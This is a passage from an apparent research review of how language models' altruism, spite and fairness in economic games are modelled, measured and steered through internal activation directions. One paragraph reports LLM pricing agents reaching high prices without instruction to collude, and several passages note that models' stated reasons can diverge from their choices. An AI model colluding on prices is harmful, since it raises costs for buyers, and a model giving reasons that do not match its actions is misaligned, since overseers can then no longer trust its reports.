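which is 20 at w = 0.5 and 50 at w = 1. Giving then rises smoothly with altruism, though selfish and spiteful dictators still both give nothing.

Random choice is another possible explanation. Levine suggests that very altruistic people may be close to indifferent and choose partly at random. A common model makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(kU), where a larger k means fewer mistakes. Average gifts can then lie anywhere between 0 and 100 even though U is linear.

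When steering changes how much a model gives, the average gift alone may not show which of these explanations applies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away an average of 22.1% under a selfish prompt, which might mean that it usually gives about 22%, or that it gives half in some runs and nothing in others. The full distribution of gifts would help tell the explanations apart. With the square-root formula and w = 0.5, the most common gift should be near 20, while linear preferences with random mistakes make zero the most common gift whenever w is below 1.

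### Rejected offers and inequity aversion

An ultimatum responder who gets an offer of y out of 100 compares y + w(100 − y) with the zero that both players get after a rejection. A selfish or altruistic responder accepts any positive offer. If w = −s, with s measuring the strength of spite, the responder rejects offers below

100s / (1 + s).

For s = 0.25, the cut-off is 20. It approaches 50 as s approaches 1, so within Levine's limits even the most spiteful responder accepts an equal split. Unlike the public goods game, the ultimatum game can therefore distinguish spite from selfishness. However, a responder's choices don't distinguish selfishness from altruism.

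Fehr and Schmidt explain rejections without spite. In their model, an inequity-averse player dislikes unequal outcomes in both directions. With two players,

U = own − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead).

The parameter α measures envy and β measures guilt. A responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is again 20 out of 100 when α = 1/3.

The cut-offs match because the two models are the same whenever the player is behind. In that case the inequity-averse player's utility is

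U = own − α(other − own) = (1 + α) × own − α × other.

When an inequity-averse player is behind, its utility is (1 + α) × own − α × other. Dividing by 1 + α doesn't change which outcome the player prefers and gives a welfare weight of w = −α/(1 + α), so an envy parameter of 1/3 is the same as w = −0.25. When the player is ahead, its utility is (1 − β) × own + β × other, which gives a positive weight of β/(1 − β). The player therefore acts like a spiteful one when behind and like an altruistic one when ahead.

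Only decisions made when a player has more money than its partner can distinguish a spiteful player from an inequity-averse one. Suppose a player has 60, its partner has 40, and the player can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the partner's money. A spiteful player with w = −0.25 pays, because the partner's loss is worth 1.25 to it. An inequity-averse player refuses, because paying would widen a gap it dislikes.

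To fit human ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have no envy and that the rest have envy values of 0.5, 1 or 4, which correspond to welfare weights of −0.33, −0.5 and −0.8 when behind. Levine, also relying mainly on ultimatum games, estimates that 72% of people have a negative weight. These similar figures are not independent evidence of widespread spite, because a rejected low offer fits either theory. Levine also notes that people showed very little spite in a four-player public goods experiment where they had the chance to be spiteful.

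Spite can also help a player in bargaining if others know about it. A proposer has to offer 20 out of 100 to a responder with w = −0.25, while a selfish responder would accept an offer close to zero. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that training could favour spiteful AI systems for this reason, and that an AI seen as less spiteful might get worse offers. They also argue that a spiteful player loses less from conflict. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder loses 30 by rejecting an offer of 30 out of 100, but the same rejection lowers U by only 12.5 for a responder with w = −0.25.

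### Beliefs about the other players

In the dictator game, the dictator doesn't need to predict the behaviour of the other player, who can't respond. In most other games, a player's choice depends on both what it wants and what it expects others to do.

This effect can be large in the ultimatum game. With the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assume, a selfish proposer dividing 100 earns 45 on average by offering 25, 60 by offering 33 and about 56 by offering 44. Its best offer is therefore a third, which an observer might mistake for moderate generosity. If the proposer believed that all responders were selfish, it would offer almost nothing.

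In the trust game, an investor gains by sending money if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. Human trustees return about 37% in Affonso's benchmark data, so a selfish investor that knew this average would send everything. An investor that expected only 20% back would need a welfare weight above about 0.17 to send anything.

In the public goods game, altruistic and inequity-averse players also respond differently to what they expect others to do. With four players and a return of 0.4, a player who puts a fixed weight above 0.5 on others' payoffs contributes regardless of what the others do. An inequity-averse player contributes only if its guilt parameter is at least 0.6 and it expects the others to contribute too, since otherwise it would fall behind them. Fehr and Schmidt show that in this setup, one player who is certain to contribute nothing is enough to stop everyone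 else from contributing. In the studies they collected, 73% of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round. Players who enjoy being ahead also contribute nothing, so they are hard to tell apart from selfish players in this game.

People contribute more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name may make people more optimistic about their partners. A change of wording could likewise alter a language model's choice by changing its forecast of what the partner will do, without changing how much it values the partner's payoff.

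Levine also argues that beliefs change the weight itself. He examined 130 final-round ultimatum games, scaled to $10, from four countries. Responders accepted every demand of about $5, 82% of demands of about $6 and 65% of demands of about $7 or more. If weights were fixed, those acceptance rates would require a large middle group to be indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it, so that 3 + 7w = 0, or w = −3/7. Levine calculates that proposers with this weight would prefer demanding $7, for a utility of 3.71, to demanding $6, for a utility of 3.43. In the data, however, the middle group demanded $6.

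He therefore lets the weight depend on what a player thinks of its opponent:

weight on the opponent = (aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ).

Here aᵢ is the player's underlying altruism, aⱼ is the altruism it believes its opponent has, and λ measures how much that belief matters. Levine uses λ = 0.45 and gives the middle group an underlying altruism of −0.22. A member of that group puts a weight of −0.43 on an opponent it believes to be very spiteful (−0.9) and −0.06 on one it believes to be altruistic (0.29). A high demand suggests a spiteful proposer, so responders reject it more often than their underlying altruism alone would lead them to.

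Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, similarly proposes that people get angry at anyone who shows less than a minimum of altruism. If either account also applies to language models, a steering vector could make a model accept more offers by changing its estimate of the proposer's altruism rather than its own underlying altruism.

### Estimating weights from a language model's choices

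Researchers can also estimate a model's welfare weights from its choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) estimates an envy parameter of 0.04 and a guilt parameter of 0.61 for GPT-4o in three two-player games. If we ignore a small third term in the paper's formula, these values correspond to welfare weights of about −0.03 when GPT-4o is behind and 1.6 when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people have at least as much envy as guilt, but GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern.

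*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal for a Gemma model, with envy at 0.454 and guilt at 0.542. The envy estimate is doubtful because it implies that the model rejects offers below about 24 out of 100, while the paper also reports that the model accepts any positive offer. Accepting any positive offer would put envy near zero, which would widen the gap between guilt and envy.

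A model's choices can also be inconsistent with its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely selfish player, then asked it both to play and to predict its partner's moves. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, this version always cooperated when it moved first. In one variant, the payoffs were 90 for defecting against a cooperator, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The model predicted that its partner would cooperate 50% of the time if it cooperated and 47% if it defected. Given those predictions, cooperating earns 27.5 on average and defecting about 50, so a selfish player should defect. Lu and colleagues suggest that the mistake came from the training examples, many of which made cooperation the best first move. Someone who inferred the model's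 preferences from its first move alone would have mistaken this error for altruism.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to reduce these ambiguities. They included the scripted partner's rule in the prompt, so the model didn't have to guess it. Their formula for choices also allowed for random mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. They fitted it to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a game about avoiding a shared loss and a game about a shared resource. They also estimated preference weights from 15 separate tests, ten established and five designed for the study. Those weights did not consistently predict play in the three games, but a formula fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in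 the others.

These results favour measuring altruism in games similar to the one of interest rather than with a questionnaire. The formula is less suited to measuring spite. It has a positive or zero weight on the partner's payoff and a separate term for the gap between the players' payoffs. This term can make the total weight on the partner's payoff negative when the model is ahead or when it is behind, but not both. The formula would therefore give a misleading estimate for a model that was spiteful whether ahead or behind.

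Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study a harder case, in which the observer doesn't know what each agent wants for itself. An agent that helps a colleague may care about the colleague or may simply enjoy the task. They prove that an observer can separate the two by watching each agent in two groups, if the groups lead to sufficiently different behaviour. In simulated three-player games, their best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, where random guessing scores 1. Their result assumes that an agent's altruism doesn't depend on its partner, an assumption Levine had to drop to explain the ultimatum data.

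### Altruism between competing sellers

In the public goods game, a player who helps the others helps the whole group. In price competition, two sellers who care about each other charge their customers more. How much more depends on demand, and the standard logit demand model makes it easy to calculate.

Each buyer chooses one of two products or buys nothing. If both products have quality a, firm i's share of buyers is

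sᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (1 + exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and a smaller μ makes buyers switch more readily to the cheaper product. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing, which has quality zero. From here on, s means one firm's market share rather than the strength of spite.

Suppose each unit costs c to make, and each firm maximises its own profit plus w times its rival's. When both charge the same price p, a tiny price rise by one firm has three effects on U, per unit of price:

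- It earns s more from the buyers who stay.
- It loses s(1 − s)/μ buyers, each worth p − c.
- It sends s²/μ of those buyers to the rival, which adds w(p − c)s²/μ to U.

At the best price, the gains and losses cancel out. Rearranging gives

p − c = μ / (1 − (1 + w)s).

The share s depends on p, so the equation must be solved numerically. The table below shows the results for quality 2, cost 1 and μ = 0.25. Profits and buyers' gains are averages per potential buyer, and the last column uses the scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is joint monopoly profit.

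| w towards the rival | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain from the market | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.39 | 0.187 | 0.794 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.307 | 0.499 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1 |

At w = 1, each firm values its rival's profit as much as its own, and both charge the price that a single owner of the two firms would choose. Compared with the case where both firms are selfish, the firms together gain about 0.23 and buyers lose about 0.39. Mild spite between the firms has the opposite effect and makes buyers better off.

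### Whose payoff counts

The harm to buyers arises because the formula leaves them out. If a seller also puts a weight of v on buyers' total gain, the result becomes

p − c = μ(1 − v) / (1 − (1 + w)s).

A weight of 0.5 on the rival alone gives a price of 1.71, while the same weight on buyers alone gives 1.24. With 0.5 on both, the price is about 1.44, slightly below the selfish price of 1.47. We therefore can't predict from the label "altruistic" whether a seller's price will rise or fall. Sun and Zhang built their altruism direction from dilemmas about charity, coworkers and volunteering, which don't show whether a seller should favour its competitor or its customers.

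Levine describes a market in which altruism makes no difference. Nine buyers bid for one object that is worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. If one buyer bids low, someone else buys the object and the other participants still share the full $10, so altruism gives a buyer no reason to bid differently. In experiments the price rose to $9.95 or $10. According to Fehr and Schmidt, inequity aversion leads to the same outcome, because no single bidder can prevent an unequal result. Selfish-looking behaviour in a market like this is therefore weak evidence about the participants' preferences.

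The formula at the start adds up everyone else's payoffs, but Villin and Dimitrakakis divide the weight by the number of other players. This raises the threshold in the four-player public goods game from 0.5 to 1.5, so a player with a weight of 1 contributes everything under the first definition and nothing under theirs. Weights from different studies can be compared only if they are converted to the same definition.

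A player may also treat some people differently from others. Macé and colleagues' definition includes spite towards a particular group, as well as vengefulness and a general wish to frustrate others. An agent could therefore be generous to a neutral partner in a test but spiteful towards a rival company's agent.

### High prices between selfish sellers

Two selfish sellers can also sustain the monopoly price if they meet repeatedly and care enough about future profits. Suppose both charge 1.925, and each will switch permanently to the competitive price of 1.47 if the other undercuts it. In the example above, the most profitable undercutting price is about 1.66. It earns 0.4117 for one round instead of 0.3375, but every later round then brings 0.2229. If δ is the value of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now, staying at the high price pays when

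δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

A seller that values next round's profit at 40% of today's is patient enough to keep its price high. The sellers don't need to care about each other or make an agreement, but each must believe that the other will retaliate if it cuts its price.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that language models can reach high prices without any instruction to collude. Their written reasons can resemble the calculation above. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one agent justified holding its price as "avoiding price wars". Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered prices, though not to the competitive level. Both findings fit selfish, forward-looking play better than altruism, but written reasons don't always reflect how a model makes its choice.

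The comparison is cleaner when the sellers know which round is last. In that round, sellers with w = 0.5 would still charge 1.71 because they value each other's profits, while selfish sellers would charge 1.47. Selfish sellers who reason backwards from the end would charge 1.47 from the start, but language models may not reason that far ahead. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stopped cooperating only in the last round of Affonso's games.

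Retaliation in the last round would point to a third motive, reciprocity. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity, in which a player expects no gain, from retaliation meant to increase future profit. In the final round, a reciprocal seller might accept a lower profit to punish an earlier price cut, while a selfish seller would charge its most profitable price.

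## Steering altruism in giving, bargaining and public goods games

If steering raises the weight a model puts on other players' payoffs, the model should give more as a dictator, contribute more to a public good and invest more in the trust game. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it should accept small offers at least as readily as before, because an altruist accepts any positive offer. Researchers have tested most of these predictions on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B. Both gave more when steered towards altruism, but Llama also demanded more as a responder.

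### Generous and selfish prompts in Llama-3.1-8B

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, begins with a plain dictator game. In the prompt, Llama is a decision maker paired with another player and has to choose how much of $100 to give away. It gives 46.4% on average, compared with 49.1% under a generous prompt and 22.1% under a selfish one.

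Llama must answer with only a whole number. The researchers take the ten most likely next tokens, keep those that are valid amounts, and average them, weighting each by its probability. No second model has to interpret the answer, and Llama can't write out its reasoning before it answers.

The "generous" average is only 2.7 points above the neutral one, and both are close to an even split. A direction built by contrasting "generous" with "selfish" therefore mostly represents the difference between splitting the money equally and keeping it. Inequity aversion fits these answers better than a fixed welfare weight, because an inequity-averse dictator gives exactly half once its guilt parameter exceeds 0.5.

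### The features behind the shift

The 2,048 sparse autoencoder features the team selected are most common in the middle of the network, around layer 20 of 32. To find out which features matter, the team patched values from the selfish run into the generous one.

| Features replaced | Fall in average giving (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 18.6 |
| 655 labelled "System 1" or "System 2" | 18.8 |
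| 328 labelled "System 2" | 10.3 |
| 327 labelled "System 1" | 1.0 |
| 327 chosen at random from the rest | 0.5 |

The two prompts differ by 27 points, so the selected features account for about 69% of the gap.

The labels come from psychology, where System 1 means fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 means slow, deliberate thinking. The team gave Llama 30 questions from each of six benchmarks. Three benchmarks, on common misconceptions, stereotypes and the sentiment of film reviews, stood for System 1. The other three, on school arithmetic, logic puzzles and multi-step questions, stood for System 2. If a feature was active on n₁ questions of the first kind and n₂ of the second, its score was

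D = (n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁).

The researchers dropped features that were rarely active and ranked the remaining 983 by D. They labelled the top third System 2 and the bottom third System 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that System 2 features have a more direct influence on the final answer. They see a parallel with people, who may need self-control to override a selfish impulse, but they caution that the labels don't mean the model has human-like thought processes.

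The large effect of System 2 features has a simpler explanation. The arithmetic questions are full of numbers and dollar amounts, while the System 1 questions contain few, so a feature that helps the model write a number would tend to be labelled System 2. The researchers listed the words that each feature makes more likely. One System 2 feature in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50", and another in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0". Changing such features changes the answer almost directly, much as changing Chojnacki's colour features did when colours stood for the two moves.

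A further patching test supports the same conclusion. Replacing features that promote words about amounts and shares substantially changed giving, while replacing features that promote emotion words had almost no effect.

Replacing System 1 features alone lowers giving by only 1.0 point, but this understates their contribution. Replacing them together with the System 2 features lowers giving by 18.8 points, 8.5 more than replacing the System 2 features alone. The two groups evidently interact, perhaps because one can partly make up for a change in the other.

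### One vector in several games

The team next combined the 655 labelled features into a steering vector and added it under the neutral prompt. Positive steering concentrated Llama's answers on an even split, and negative steering moved them towards zero. The researchers then used the same vector in other games. Positive steering raised ultimatum offers, public goods contributions, and transfers in versions of the dictator game where the recipient gets 25 cents or $4 for each dollar given up. Negative steering lowered all of these. In the trust game, the average investment was 16.4% of the endowment without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering.

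Without steering, Llama gives away 46.4% as a dictator but invests only 16.4%. This is strange if Llama has a fixed welfare weight, because giving requires a higher weight than investing.

Inequity aversion can explain the low investment. An investor who sends $25 keeps $75 and the trustee receives $75, so an investor who wants equality and expects nothing back sends at most $25. But it can't explain the steered investment of $43.20, which leaves the investor with about $57 and the trustee with about $130. The steered model may give weight to the trustee's payoff or predict that money will come back. It may also just favour numbers near half the endowment.

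The ultimatum responder's decision helps to separate these explanations. In this version the responder names the smallest offer it would accept, and positive steering raised that minimum. Altruism can't explain the increase, because a larger number is the less kind choice here, whereas it is the kinder choice in all the other games. A stronger norm of equal division could explain it, and so could a general pull towards half.

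Zhang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether the vector changes numerical answers in general. They steered Llama while it solved three short puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't increase every number the model writes.

This test is less able to rule out that the vector pulls answers towards half, because each puzzle has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and there is little reason for either to move towards 50. A stricter control would let the model choose any amount in a task where nobody else benefits. The study includes two such tasks, in which the model divides $100 between a safe and a risky investment, or between today and next year. The vector shifted these choices too. The paper relates this to evidence that people's social preferences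 are correlated with their attitudes to risk and time, but a vector that affects how Llama fills in any amount between 0 and 100 would produce similar results.

### The same label for an opposite change

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) counted a responder's acceptance of a low offer as altruistic. It used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which started accepting offers at about 30 tokens out of 100 without intervention. A prompt that described the model as altruistic lowered this threshold to about 10. Steering towards altruism in this sense makes a responder less demanding, whereas the vector from the dictator game made the smaller Llama more demanding.

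Neither result isolates altruism. A purely selfish responder would also accept 10 tokens. Fan and colleagues trained their probe on accepted and rejected offers, and accepted offers tend to be larger, so the probe may partly measure the size of the offer. Adding the probe's direction did let them set the threshold at targets between 30 and 60 tokens.

Careful prompting worked about as well as steering. When the prompt contained worked examples with written reasoning, changing the share of examples that ended in acceptance moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens. Steering had a clearer advantage in a lottery game, where the same kind of prompting barely changed how much risk the model took.

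### An altruism direction from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang built their direction from answers to moral dilemmas rather than a game, so its effect on games can't come from wording that the games share with the training text. They added the direction at layer 20 while Qwen chose a move and briefly justified its choice.

Four of the six games were the dictator game, the trust game, the ultimatum game and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the fifth, two agents each take up to 100 fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the sixth, the "apology game", the model has caused another agent to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.

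They first tested whether the direction could be used to measure altruism. For each game, they collected 50 answers under each of five altruistic instructions, under each of five selfish instructions and with no instruction. Altruistic instructions raised both the reading along the direction and the altruism score given by GPT-4.1-mini. Readings were also higher in games where the altruistic instructions produced more altruistic answers. Selfish instructions, however, produced about the same readings and scores as no instruction, so the readings did not distinguish selfish prompts from neutral ones.

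Steering had a large effect on choices. The average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Offers in the ultimatum game and payments in the apology game also rose, and Qwen cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

Steering also changed the language of the justifications, which read more like an economics textbook under negative steering and more like moral advice under positive steering. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a coefficient of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at 3. The word "kind" never appeared at −3, but appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at 3.

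Negative steering affected choices much less. Qwen became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but beyond that its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers increased again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. The effect down to −2 may be weak simply because Qwen's average gift started at $15, which left little room to fall. Llama's started at $46 and did move towards zero. This can't explain the later increase in Qwen's gifts and offers, but strong steering also made its answers less coherent, so the increase may be a sign that steering had damaged the model.

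The instructions used to build the direction may also contribute. The selfish instructions tell the model to protect its own time and money and to help when it can expect something in return. None tells it to harm anyone, so steering away from altruism along this direction is a poor test of spite.

### When the model sounds kinder than it acts

In the apology game, the altruism score tripled when the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only half. Sun and Zhang found a wider gap when they repeated the procedure for forgiveness, which they defined as giving second chances and being willing to restore broken trust.

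The forgiveness direction was tested in eight scenarios. In one, the model plays a trust game with a partner who previously kept everything. In another, the partner has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. Positive steering raised the forgiveness score in every scenario, but in the trust, punishment and partner-choice scenarios, the model's choices became less forgiving as the steering coefficient rose.

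The written answers partly explain the trust result. Without steering, Qwen tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and mention the possible gains from investing. Under strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed sending about $30 as a cautious first step. GPT-4.1-mini rated this language as highly forgiving, although Qwen was sending less money.

A cautious first step is arguably consistent with the definition, which includes restoring trust but doesn't specify how quickly. A smaller investment may therefore be a poor measure of forgiveness. The punishment scenario is harder to explain this way, since paying to make a partner lose money is plainly unforgiving.

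The gap is less surprising given how the directions were made, because many of the instructions are about what to recommend. One is to "advocate strongly for giving people second chances", and several of the altruism instructions are about advising other people. The directions therefore separate text that recommends a trait from text that recommends caution or self-interest. Adding them should change what the model recommends, but won't necessarily change the moves it chooses itself.

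Using GPT-4.1-mini for several jobs could exaggerate the apparent success of steering. It selected the answers used to build the directions, scored the steered answers, extracted the chosen move and rated coherence. Each direction therefore points partly towards text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as altruistic or forgiving, so a higher score from the same model is weak evidence that the trait itself has changed. The score also covers the whole answer, so warm language can offset an ungenerous choice.

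The coherence rating could also be high for an answer whose reasons contradict its choice, because GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to ignore whether answers were correct or logical. Dollar amounts are more reliable, because reading "$55" from an answer takes little judgement. The increase from $15 to $55 is therefore better evidence of a behavioural change than any of the scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by reading the choice from token probabilities, but without written reasons they can't detect a gap between the model's stated reasons and its choices. An experiment could avoid the problems and still detect that gap by having the model enter its choice in a separate field and scoring the justification with the amounts removed.

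### Expectations of other players

To separate a model's altruism from its beliefs about its partner, Sun and Zhang built another direction from instructions to expect altruism or selfishness from others. They rewrote the games so that Qwen predicted the other agent's move, for example how much that agent would give Qwen as a dictator.

The expectations direction changed these predictions more than the original altruism direction did, and more consistently in the intended way. The same was true for forgiveness. Qwen therefore seems to represent its own altruism and the altruism it predicts in others in partly different ways.

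Sun and Zhang suggest that the two might be adjusted independently. Their comparison supports only part of this claim, because it measures only how both directions affect predictions. A fuller test would also steer along the expectations direction and measure how much Qwen gives as a dictator. That amount should stay the same, because a dictator doesn't need to predict the recipient's behaviour. If it rose, the expectations direction would also be changing the model's own generosity.

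### Isolating one variable in the prompt

Researchers who use language models to simulate people often give them a persona, such as a 40-year-old woman. In *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2025) tried to isolate how each part of the persona affects Llama-3.1-8B's decision as the dictator in the dictator game.

Each player in the experiment starts with $20, and the dictator controls another $20. A transfer of $10 therefore leaves both players with $30. The prompt varied at random in four ways:

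- the dictator's gender;
- the dictator's age, from 20 to 60;
- whether the dictator could only give money or could also take it;
- whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards.

Ma also asked the model to calculate the final amounts and discarded the trials where it got them wrong, which left 571 of 1,000. The model gave nothing in 200 of these and $10 in the other 371.

The wording of the options had the largest effect. The odds of giving something were 2.88 times as high when the dictator could only give as when it could also take. Expecting to meet the recipient multiplied the odds by 2.26. A female persona multiplied them by 1.24, but this effect was not statistically significant, and age had almost no effect.

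For gender, Ma uses the mean difference in activations between trials with a female persona and trials with a male one. Because the other variables are random, their influence should mostly cancel out. To remove any remaining overlap with another variable such as age, Ma subtracts the part of the gender vector g that lies along the age vector h:

g′ = g − ((g · h) / (h · h)) h.

If g = (2, 1) and h = (0, 1), then g′ = (2, 0).

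Ma then builds a decision vector d, the average activation when the model gives $10 minus the average when it gives nothing. The vector used for steering is the part of g′ that lies along d:

p = ((g′ · d) / (d · d)) d.

With d = (1, 1), the example gives p = (1, 1). The last step, which is meant to make the intervention precise by removing anything unrelated to the decision, also removes what was specific to gender, because p is always a multiple of d. Treating age the same way gives h′ = (−0.4, 0.8) and a final vector of (0.2, 0.2), which points in the same direction. Steering "gender" and steering "age" therefore differ only in strength and possibly sign.

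The model gave $10 more often when it could only give, so the $10 average used to compute the decision vector d contains more prompts with that wording. Ma found that the vector for the give-or-take wording pointed in almost the same direction as d. This could mean that the wording strongly influences the decision, as Ma concludes, or that d largely represents the wording itself.

Ma added the gender vector at each of 31 layers and at 61 strengths from −30 to 30, and ran 1,000 trials in each of the 1,891 settings. For each setting, Ma estimated the regression coefficient for a female persona, which measures how much more likely the model is to give as a woman than as a man. The coefficient was significant in 320 settings (17%) and positive in 315 of these. The significant positive coefficients ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, which means the odds of giving were about 1.4 to 1.9 times as high for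 a female persona.

The coefficients were almost uncorrelated with the steering strength (absolute correlation below 0.05), and most were positive even when the strength was negative. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

The results look much the same as they would if steering had done nothing. Without steering, the coefficient was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If every setting had that underlying coefficient, chance would make about 20% of the estimates significant, and nearly all of those would be positive. The number of usable trials also varied about as much as expected by chance. Its standard deviation across settings was 15.3, compared with the roughly 15.4 expected if every setting had the same success rate.

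There is also no clear reason why this intervention should have changed the gender gap. The experimenter adds the same vector to every trial, whether the persona is male or female, so it should push both groups in the same direction. Ma's study is good evidence that wording affects Llama's generosity, but it doesn't show that steering can control the effect of one persona variable.

### Why unsteered giving ranges from 15% to 46%

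The three studies started from very different levels of generosity. Ma's average works out at $6.50 out of $20, or 32%.

| Study | Model | How the model answered | Average gift without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | A whole number only | 46% |
| Ma | Llama-3.1-8B | An amount and the resulting totals | 32% |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | An amount and a short justification | 15% |

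The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the dictator game in ten neutral wordings, with ten repetitions each. Most models usually split the money equally. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which chose self-interested splits more often than the others.

But in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a Qwen model gave more than the human players did. The two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B also differ by 14 points. Ma's prompts included personas and sometimes allowed the dictator to take money, and Ma excluded 43% of trials for faulty arithmetic.

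Small differences in wording can have even larger effects. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) described the same game from different perspectives. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% when the prompt asked it to advise the dictator, but gave about 46% when it played the dictator. Asking a model to justify its answer changed the average offer by at most about six percentage points, so the request for a justification in Sun and Zhang's prompt is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

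Einwiller and colleagues found that the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, can also affect how generous a model is. The long system prompts written for the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several other models more generous, while a short one such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little. In the same study, Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

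Researchers would need to run Llama and Qwen on both studies' prompts to separate the effects of model and wording. Until then, the 31-point gap can't be read as a difference in altruism between the two models. The gap also makes their steering effects hard to compare, because Qwen's average gift rose by $40, while Llama's could rise by less than $4 before reaching an even split.

### What transfer between games supports

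Steering with a direction derived from moral dilemmas raised Qwen's gifts, and steering with one derived from the dictator game raised Llama's investments and contributions. Both results are evidence that the effect of steering isn't tied to one exact prompt. Qwen wrote justifications, so steering might have changed its choices by changing that text, but the effect in Llama didn't depend on written reasons, because it wrote only a number.

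Shared wording remains a plausible explanation for the Llama results. The model must answer each game prompt with "ONLY an integer x", and most of the prompts then describe $x as going to someone else and the rest as kept by the model. A vector taken from the last token of such a prompt may represent how to fill in x.

Cook and colleagues provide a better test of this. They disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides what discount to offer a buyer. They built a vector by contrasting instructions to be "a rationally optimizing agent" with ones to be "a fair and equitable agent". Every training prompt described the currency trade, but the vector also considerably changed offers in the ordinary dictator game in four models (Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2). Steering towards fairness moved offers towards an even split, and steering towards optimisation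 moved them towards zero.

The effect therefore persists when the story changes. But both versions ask for a proportion called p, so the shared answer format could contribute here too.

Another possibility is that the models recognise the games. When Llama-3.3-70B played the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues found that its most active features included ones labelled as game theory and negotiation offers. A lower-ranked feature related to descriptions of experiments on research participants. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature in models' explanations. In one, Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Phi 4 appears to have applied reasoning that makes sense in the well-known ultimatum game to a less familiar game, in which the proposer keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses.

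Steering effects could transfer between games because the model recognises the games, without any general concern for others. Adding a fairness vector might make the model more likely to recall how people behaved in these experiments, which would raise giving, investment and contributions together. Subtracting it might make the model recall the textbook solution, which would lower all three. Qwen uses the word "utility" more under negative steering, which fits this account but would also fit a real change in priorities.

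The currency disguise generally lowered giving, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in that version. Cook and colleagues attribute this partly to the models recalling less of the literature. But the disguise also replaces a person with an institutional buyer and a gift with a discount, and even a generous person might see no reason to give money to a bank. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the original generosity came from recall.

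A more informative test would use an unfamiliar game in which the kinder choice is the smaller number. The fishing game used by Sun and Zhang comes close, because taking fewer fish leaves more for the other agent. Steering towards altruism raised Qwen's score in that game, but the score is again GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the answer. The number of fish Qwen took would be stronger evidence, since a pull towards larger numbers would increase the catch while altruism would reduce it.

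## Steering in repeated dilemmas and negotiation

Steering changes a single move in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game or a conversation, that move becomes part of the history both sides read before they act again. The partner may reward it or retaliate, and later partners may hear about it. The same steering can therefore have a large effect against one opponent and almost none against another.

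### A small push against two opponents

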